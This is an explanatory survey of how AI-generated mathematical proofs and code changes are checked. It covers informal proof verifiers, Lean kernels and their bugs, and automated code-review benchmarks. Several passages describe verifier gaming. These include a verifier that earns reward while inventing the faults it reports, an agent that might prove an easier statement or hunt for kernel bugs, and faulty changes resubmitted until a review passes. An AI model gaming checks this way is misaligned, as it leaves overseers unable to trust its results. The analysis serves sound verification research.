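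Aletheia found a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. For any function f, the theorem provides a graph that needs ℵ₁ colours and in which every part needing k colours, for k of 3 or more, has at least f(k − 3) points. Aletheia chose f(x) = 2^(2^x). A part with n points then needs at most

log₂(log₂ n) + 3

colours. Points of one colour have no links between them, so the most common colour supplies an unlinked set of at least

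n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3)

points. With 65,536 points, at most seven colours are needed, and at least 9,363 points share one of them. As n grows, the divisor grows more slowly than n^ε, however small ε is, so the set eventually exceeds n^(1−ε).

This argument is correct, and it answers the question on the website. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had meant a different question. He had stated the problem correctly in a joint paper in 1982 but misstated it in a 1995 paper, which the website copied accurately. Feng and colleagues explain that a stronger version of the problem was missing the condition that the whole graph have only ℵ₁ points. Another Google model had already solved the stronger version without this condition, using a far larger graph.

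This error was in the problem's statement, so a stricter reading of the proof wouldn't have exposed it. The verifier would have needed to compare the statement with Erdős's other papers.

### Searching the literature

The researchers spent more time and effort finding out whether solutions were already published and whether they addressed the intended problem than checking whether they were correct. The number of apparently new solutions fell from a high of nine to five by the first paper and four by the second, and two of those four solved only part of a problem. If a pass should mean that a solution is correct, addresses the intended problem and is new, the verifier's precision was 2%.

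Some earlier solutions were in unlikely places. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answered one problem, although its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked it. Another problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection exam for China's olympiad team. The researchers searched Aletheia's logs for signs of copying, but they could not rule out that the model had learned a solution during training and reproduced it without credit.

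### Training a verifier and a checker of its criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had a model write solutions. Experts scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list a proof's faults and predict its score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, the training reward was

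1 − |s′ − s|,

provided that the report had the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the faults it reports. The researchers therefore used expert-graded reports to train a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a report rated 0.5 earned half as much.

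The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, these quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had already been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the gain could therefore come from reports that are rated higher without being more accurate.

The generator learned to criticise its own work too. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws, which supports Aletheia's use of a separate step. In training, it wrote a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and earned

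0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of predicted score) × (quality of assessment).

A generator that accurately assesses its own fatally flawed proof earns 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples, which Shao and colleagues produced automatically. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a fault by majority vote. A proof received the lowest score if enough reports giving that score passed this check, and 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This process entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert opinion.

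For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones using the criticisms from those checks, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

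Passing 64 readings is a demanding standard. If the model accepts a correct proof in 99% of readings, and the readings are independent, the proof will pass all 64 only 53% of the time. But the standard does little to catch an error that the model can't recognise, because the model will miss it in every reading.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar loop using only prompts. A model solves the problem under one prompt and lists critical errors and gaps in the justification under another. An optional step removes mistaken criticisms, much as the meta-verifier does. The model then revises its solution, and the loop accepts a version that passes five readings in a row.

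With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this loop solved five of the six IMO problems. The models scored 21% to 38% when each instead chose the best of its own 32 solutions. Huang and Yang found that the verifier rarely missed critical errors but sometimes objected to trivial gaps. They didn't measure how often it made either mistake.

### Aletheia on FirstProof

The Erdős figures are for a system from December 2025 and don't show what models of late 2026 can do. Google's base model was substantially stronger by January 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

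Aletheia's next public test, in February 2026, was FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' current research whose proofs had never appeared online. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent with different base models. Both offered answers to the same six problems and none to the other four.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
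|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Google reports six problems solved, counting the better answer to each. The team chose its preferred answers partly with its own expertise, so a user without that expertise might have picked some of the wrong ones. Nine of the 12 individual answers (75%) were correct. This is much better than 31.5%, but the problems were different, and each was known to have a fairly short proof.

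Every answer had also passed a check in which Deep Think acted as a journal reviewer. In this check, Deep Think rejected one wrong answer to a seventh problem. It rated version A's proof for problem 7 as fixable and revised it, but the revised proof was still wrong because it relied on a rule about symmetries of geometric spaces without establishing the conditions the rule requires.

None of the seven experts found an error in version B's answer to problem 8, but they disagreed about whether some vague steps needed more detail before the proof could count as correct. The ground truth for a written proof therefore depends partly on how much the reader is willing to fill in.

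The organisers graded a second batch themselves in June, with about 30 expert referees. Aletheia did not take part. Four other systems produced 39 solutions, and at least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that the solutions often treated routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them "standard arguments". A verifier that checks every line equally closely could easily overrate such a proof.

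### How well newer models grade proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 888 expert-graded proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems.

| Model | Valid proofs passed (t) | Invalid proofs passed (f) | t/f | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 27% | 3.0 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 29% | 2.7 | 56% |
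| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 51% | 1.8 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 62% | 1.6 | 35% |

If one candidate in ten were correct, a proof that GPT-5.5 passed would still have only about a 25% chance of being correct. Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary mixture. The last column shows that the loophole DeepSeek found in training also affects ordinary grading. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but about a quarter of those rejections did not soundly explain what was wrong.

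Closer reading catches more errors but can also reject more good proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested 21 proofs, mostly from FirstProof. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. When an agent had to write out the justification for every step, it caught all 10 but passed only 8 of the 11 valid proofs. In one of the three it rejected, it would not assume a property that specialists in the field take for granted. Unstated conventions also caused many of Aletheia's misreadings, but those led to false acceptances.

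*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system that divides proof checking between two roles. A proposer examines the whole proof and then smaller and smaller pieces, listing every possible error. A validator then decides, one at a time, whether each suspected error is real and serious. The reasoning is that confirming a particular error is easier than finding it.

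They compared this with a vote among 16 readings of the whole proof, deliberately using a weak model, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when at most 5% of valid ones were wrongly rejected.

| Method | Putnam problems | Hard2Verify | FirstProof problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 16 readings | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

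In the experiments, adding more votes soon stopped helping. The 5% limit on false rejections is less certain than it looks, because the FirstProof set had only 35 valid proofs, which allowed just one false rejection. The researchers also set the threshold using the same proofs on which they reported the results.

Filtering can still save human reviewers a lot of reading. If 5% of candidates are valid, the vote would leave people about 14 proofs to read for every valid one on the FirstProof problems, and the trained version of OSVerify would leave about nine.

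OSVerify has since checked new research using stronger models. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the team examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived correction. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, also used it on a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had found no errors. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places in the paper and suggested how to fix it. The system's developers chose these successes, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms on research papers.

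## Proofs checked by computer in Lean

A model that reads a proof 64 times can miss the same error every time. Formal proofs avoid this problem because every step is in a language precise enough for an ordinary program to check. Lean is one such language. Its users share a library, Mathlib, with about 2.5 million lines of definitions and proved theorems.

### What the kernel checks

This is a complete Lean theorem:

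```
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n there is a larger number m. The second line proves it by supplying the number n + 1 and a library theorem that n < n + 1.

Every proof has to pass Lean's *kernel*, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component. The kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems or a few axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). It checks whatever the rest of Lean produces, so bugs elsewhere shouldn't let a false theorem through.

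Suppose an agent's first attempt offers n itself as the larger number:

```
  ⟨n, Nat.le_refl n⟩
```

Lean rejects this attempt with an error message showing that the proof should establish n < n but only establishes n ≤ n. The agent reads the message, changes the number to n + 1, looks up the matching library theorem and tries again.

Long proofs can produce hundreds of errors at once. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) handles this with `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean provisionally accepts in place of a missing proof. If several rounds of repair fail, the system replaces the innermost faulty block with `sorry` and runs Lean again, repeating this until the whole file compiles. Each placeholder then becomes a smaller theorem to prove separately. The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, at costs ranging from about $4 to $57 and averaging $18.50. Gemini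 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, solved none of them in 32 single attempts.

Generating proofs takes most of the time. *Eureka* (2026), a public proving service that uses an open-weight model, proved 670 of the 672 problems in one Putnam collection. The model took up 86% of the running time and Lean's checks 9%. *OEIS Open* (2026) had a simple agent try to prove or disprove open conjectures about number sequences, and capped its spending at $50 per conjecture on the full set and $200 on a smaller one.

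### Why more attempts are safe

Tests sometimes accept wrong programs, which limits how much an agent gains from repeated attempts. Suppose only one in 10,000 attempts at a hard theorem is correct. A verifier that accepted 1% of wrong attempts would accept about 100 wrong ones for every correct one. If Lean's kernel accepts no wrong attempts, the agent may need thousands of tries, but the first accepted attempt is a correct proof.

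Giving the generator feedback is safe for the same reason. With a sound kernel, the only way to pass is to prove the theorem, so a generator that learns from error messages has no gaps to exploit. Even a simple loop can therefore do well with enough computing power. According to *Eureka*, a basic generate-and-check loop matched a more elaborate agent on nine open Erdős problems, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

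Checking a proof in Lean only works if the statement stays fixed. An agent that can change the statement may end up proving an easier one, much as Aletheia did when it misread Erdős problems. In a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2025), Lean users worried that AI-written proofs might contain "subtle hacks". One proposal was that people should only have to read the theorem's statement and definitions.

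A person writes the statement in one file, with the placeholder `sorry` as its proof, and the agent works in another. A tool called Comparator then confirms that the agent's file proves exactly the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, this guarantee assumes that the kernel is correct and that the agent's code can't escape the isolated sandbox it runs in.

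Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters in theory. He makes two practical exceptions, because developers have to update proofs about software when the code changes, and very complicated proofs can exhaust a checker's memory.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of it with Claude and made it public on 20 November 2026. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files totalling about 17 million lines. It came without a human-readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

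Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four criteria.

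The statement came from Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The statement would be false if it didn't exclude −2, −4 and so on, because ζ is also zero at those points. It includes the condition s ≠ 1 because ζ has no finite value at 1, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input.

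Experts had examined this statement long before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it and also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition of ζ could easily have made proofs of known results fail, so those proofs are evidence that the definition is right.

The certifiers and other mathematicians inspected several things that a successful run of Lean doesn't settle:

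| What they inspected | How | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Compared the Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte | Someone has altered a definition |
| Theorem proved | Two programs compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | The code proves something else under the same name |
| Axioms and unfinished steps | Listed every axiom the theorem depends on | The proof assumes what it should prove |
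| Validity of each step | Ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof | One checker has a bug, or the proof's code interferes with Lean |

Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. An unfinished step marked with `sorry` would have added a fourth, because `sorry` assumes the missing result.

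The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. Two independent checkers, nanoda and con-leche, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and just over three minutes on 64, respectively. Older versions of two checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A third, lean4lean, stopped at its default step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. Neither outcome is evidence against the proof, but an automatic system that treated every missing verdict as a failure would have rejected it.

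In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo compiled all the files, listed the axioms and reran every file through the kernel. He then used nanoda to check the 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the main results depend on. None of these checks found an error.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both used Claude Code to run their checks, and Claude also wrote much of con-leche. But ordinary programs, including nanoda and Lean's own kernel, checked the proof, and anyone can run them again. Relying on Claude's judgment of the proof would have been a concern, because models can miss the same errors.

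The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's release also proved the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ, but those statements were not in Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of them use a strict inequality to exclude zeros that don't lie on the line. With "less than or equal to" instead, the statements would be false. Rubinstein's check includes an explanation of why the statements express the intended hypotheses.

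On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed this with Comparator, and six kernels had accepted the proof in a five-hour run. Rubinstein ran Comparator without its sandbox because his computing cluster did not allow it, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

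### When two checkers accepted a false proof

Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, is a program and can have bugs, although Stroebl and colleagues called proof checkers oracles, meaning that they never pass a wrong candidate. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number x with 3x + 1. The proof was false, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, another proof checker.

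*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in the checker nanoda. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the kernel bug was reported, and a fix for nanoda's bug already existed. Using several checkers therefore helps only if they are up to date.

Before that explanation appeared, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that passed the main kernel. De Moura's account describes such cases. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity found further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These bugs came from a deliberate search, so they don't show how often a second checker would matter in ordinary use.

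The worry for the resampling argument is that an agent that can't find a proof will look for a kernel bug instead. An ordinary wrong proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but a long search for anything that passes might trigger one. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean and a single command that rechecks a project with all of them. One, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which protects against bugs in Lean's own compiler. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which is somewhat circular, but a false proof would now have to get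 past several very different programs. Developers can test new checkers on the public Lean Kernel Arena, whose cases include proofs that a checker should reject.

Large projects are also difficult to check. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some proposed libraries would exceed a billion. De Moura says current methods of using external checkers can't handle projects that large.

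### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Two other projects produced Lean proofs of theorems that people had already proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run by a team of Claude agents in August 2026. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The agents followed the published argument of Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor and finished in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

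The agents shared the work through a graph of theorem statements, which recorded what each theorem depended on. They wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved the theorems. People wrote the one-line goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but wrote no other Lean and no mathematics.

Before work started on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. A false intermediate statement can't corrupt the final theorem, because nobody can prove it, but it can waste a lot of work. The agents also reviewed one another's estimates. One agent expected a lemma to take days, but another noticed that the lemma's proof needed a theorem that the project had estimated would take months.

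The company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. According to Buzzard, the file that states the theorem uses more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-generated Lean code.

The two results differ most in how hard their statements are to check. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses definitions that Mathlib already had. To check the statement of the classification, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family.

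He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would not accept any proof of it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, which could make the theorem weaker than intended but still provable.

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates two kinds of error in a formal statement. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so a version that doesn't require positive numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and no proof of it will compile. A version that mistakenly adds the condition a = b to the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ is true and easy to prove, since no positive nth power is twice another when n > 2. Lean would accept that proof, and only someone who read the statement would notice the problem.

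### What a pass leaves open

Some releases don't state the main result in Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that, of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily be misled.

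The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written argument. An AI that translates a flawed argument may repair or replace the flawed step so that Lean accepts the proof. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but the written argument remains unchecked.

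Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text. Because this result is about all possible texts, experts can still check one short statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. The result is a bigger obstacle to validating a whole paper automatically.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so someone still has to search the literature, as in the Erdős project. A proof may also be valid even though nobody understands it. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from 13 others stated in classical terms, but does not yet fully prove any of them.

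## Automated review of code changes

Lean can check a proof because someone has stated exactly what the proof should establish. Most software has no such statement, so a developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it is merged into the main code. Agents now produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Many companies have therefore added an automated review, in which agents look for faults that the author's checks missed.

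### One change from proposal to comment

Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for the company's review service, describes the stages of reviewing a code change, such as a change to how a website keeps its users logged in. Its sample report lists two faults in this kind of change.

1. **Context.** Agents read the changed lines and the code around them, along with any review rules the team has written. Here they also need the code that logs users out, which the change may not touch.
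2. **Search.** Several agents work in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. One reports that renewing a login can collide with logging out and leave the old session active. Another reports that a function returns 0 when it gets a malformed expiry date.
3. **Verification.** A separate step checks each suspected fault against what the code actually does. For the login fault, a test could start a renewal, log the user out before it finishes, and then try the old session. If the session still works, the test fails and the fault is real.
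4. **Removing duplicates.** The system merges reports of the same fault.
5. **Ranking.** It marks the login fault "important", meaning that the developer should fix it before merging, and the expiry fault a "nit". A third label covers faults that were there before the change.
6. **Decision.** It posts comments on the affected lines but never blocks the change. A team that wants to block changes can have its own software read the number of important findings.

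Automated code review is a small generate-verify-select loop in which the candidates are suspected faults. Services differ in how strictly they verify them. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a deeper review that reproduces every finding in a sandbox before reporting it. False findings can still get through, because a reviewer that misreads the requirements can write a test that correct code fails. Requiring reproduction also discards real faults that a sandbox can't reproduce, such as those that depend on an outside service.

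Voting is another filter. Bugbot, a reviewer from the coding-tool company Cursor, originally read each change eight times with the files in a different order, as Kaplan, in *Building a better Bugbot*, explains. It dropped any bug that only one reading had found, then passed the rest to a validator model. Suppose each reading notices a real bug 30% of the time and imagines a particular false one 5% of the time. If the readings are independent, at least two of the eight will report the real bug with probability

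1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷ = 74%,

and the false one with probability 6%. Reporting everything that any reading found would give 94% and 34%.

### 40 right alarms and 95 wrong ones

Most changes are sound, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Take 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty, and a reviewer that detects 80% of the faulty ones and raises an alarm on 10% of the sound ones. It raises

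0.8 × 50 = 40 correct alarms and 0.1 × 950 = 95 false ones.

Only 30% of the alarms are correct. Detecting every faulty change would raise that share to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 81%. Blocking every flagged change would delay 95 sound changes to stop 40 faulty ones, which is a good reason to comment on flagged changes instead.

A clean review is much more reliable than an alarm. Of the 865 changes that raise no alarm, 10 are faulty, so 98.8% are sound, compared with 95% before the review. But the 98.8% figure applies only if each change is reviewed once. If an agent keeps making cosmetic edits to a faulty change and resubmitting it, and each review independently has a 20% chance of missing the fault, the change has a 49% chance of getting a clean review within three tries.

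Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI tuned the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. They accepted slightly lower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. A comment is worth posting if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

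Suppose a developer needs 20 minutes to check a comment and loses another 10 if it is wrong. If 30% of comments are correct, each correct one must save about 90 minutes on average, by catching a fault early, to make up for the time spent on all of them. If 81% are correct, about 27 minutes is enough. Even a correct comment may never be worth the interruption if it points out a typing error in someone's private notebook.

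Some changes to a reviewer improve detection while reducing false alarms. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code, human graders found that it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Special training improved its reviews further.

OpenAI uses different settings for the checks that grade code during model training. Oversensitivity is acceptable in these checks because no developer has to read their output, and the checks can also use extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using one verifier for both training and review, because a generator that learns to satisfy it may write overly cautious or stylised code.

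Anthropic seems to have weighed the trade-off differently. O'Reilly reports that Anthropic chose a high detection rate for its own reviews because its engineers take full responsibility for their changes and need a reviewer they can trust.

### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports results from the company's own use of the service. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The reviewer found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

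That last figure counts only the findings that someone marked. It misses wrong comments that developers ignored, so it is not a false alarm rate. The rise to 54% shows that reviewers now comment more, which is useful only if the comments are good. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton links the rise to a rule that agents must write a proof of each finding.

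A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. At that price, finding the 40 faults in the example would cost $375 to $625 per fault, not counting developers' time.

OpenAI and Cursor measure how often authors act on review comments. Within OpenAI, authors respond to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments with a code change. When a change merges, Cursor uses a language model to decide whether the author fixed each reported bug. Between July 2025 and January 2026, the share of reported bugs that were fixed rose from 52% to over 70%, and the number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Fixed bugs per review therefore more than doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.5.

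In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao applied Cursor's measure to six products on public repositories. Bugbot scored highest at 78%, Codex scored 45% and Google's Gemini Code Assist scored lowest at 31%. Cursor was comparing its own product with its competitors' products, and different teams use the products on different code. Zhao also counts bugs that developers left unfixed as false alarms, but a developer may postpone fixing a real bug or make a change that wasn't needed.

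An automated reviewer can score well on one measure and poorly on another. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Code Assist on 174 pull requests that were each known to have introduced a bug. Model judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs.

### Four ways to test a reviewer

| Test | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | Detection of faults whose position is known, and false alarms on the original code | Mistakes unlike the ones the testers thought of |
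| Past bugs | Detection of mistakes that developers really made | Bugs nobody has found, and whether the reviewer's other comments are right |
| Authors' responses | Whether developers consider the comments worth acting on | Every fault the reviewer failed to mention |
| Faults found after merging | Harm that got past the review | Faults nobody has noticed yet, and the cost of false alarms |

Anthropic's security team tests each new reviewer by planting malicious changes to see whether it catches them. A person must approve the reviewer's comments until the team trusts it. Clinton gives no detection rates.

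Anthropic ran its reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so they were probably harder to catch than average. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised in this test. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no figure.

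Public benchmarks are usually built from past bugs, which can make a reviewer look much less precise than it is. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), agents searched 20 whole repositories for bugs. At most 8.1% of any agent's findings matched a bug that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. But a panel of models, told to demonstrate each bug by running code, judged 84% of a sample of the unmatched findings to be real. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a verdict. Most of the apparent false alarms were bugs that maintainers had not fixed and perhaps would never think worth fixing.

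The same problem affects tests based on old review comments. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares reviewers' output with 1,505 reference comments. It reports a precision of 25 to 38% for its own tool and 7 to 8% for some Claude Code configurations, but some of the unmatched comments may be correct. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turns human reviewers' comments into tests instead of comparing wording. A separate agent revises the code using the automated review, and the tests are run on the result. The automated reviewers identified about 40% of the issues, though a failed test could also be due to the revising agent.

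### 1,000 changes with a known bug

The strongest independent test of 2026 is CRBugBench, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built it from 98 open-source projects in five programming languages. Human reviewers had caught half of its 1,000 bugs before merging and missed the other half, which developers fixed later.

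To find the escaped bugs, the researchers traced the lines changed in each later fix back to the pull request that had last edited them. Language models then removed cases where that pull request had not caused the bug. In a hand check of 40 tasks from both halves, 37 were valid.

Each agent got a copy of the project as it stood at the time, without any later history, and was not told that the change contained a bug. It wrote a list of findings, ranked by severity. Three models from different companies voted on whether any finding matched the known bug, and their verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 40 samples. The main score was the share of bugs found within the top five findings.

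| Model | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs that escaped review | Findings per change | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 | $0.24 |

The 64.2% is the most useful number here because it shows how much an agent could add to human review. The paper's estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs is the average of 100% and 64.2%.

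Part of Opus 5's lead comes from reporting more findings. Averaged over both halves, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.6 points when the top five findings counted, but by 5.7 points when only the first counted. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and usually no more than one matched the known bug. Nobody judged the others, so the benchmark can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate. It also includes only faulty changes.

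*CR-Bench-v2* reported a much lower top score, with the best reviewer finding about a third of the known bugs. The reviewers it tested used older or smaller models, and all except Gemini Code Assist worked from the changed lines without exploring the repository.

In CRBugBench, the six strongest models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Agents spent 8% of their turns running code. In one change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the change description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A human or model author could therefore get a faulty change past these reviewers with a confident description.

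When the test was repeated on 800 changes from two large private repositories, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source set. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the public projects' later fixes in training, which can't have happened with the private code.

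### Does the reviewer need to come from another family?

When Anthropic launched its service, a user quoted by InfoQ (2026) objected that having Claude review code that Claude had written "does not even meet minimum safety standard". The usual recommendation is to have a model from another company review the code.
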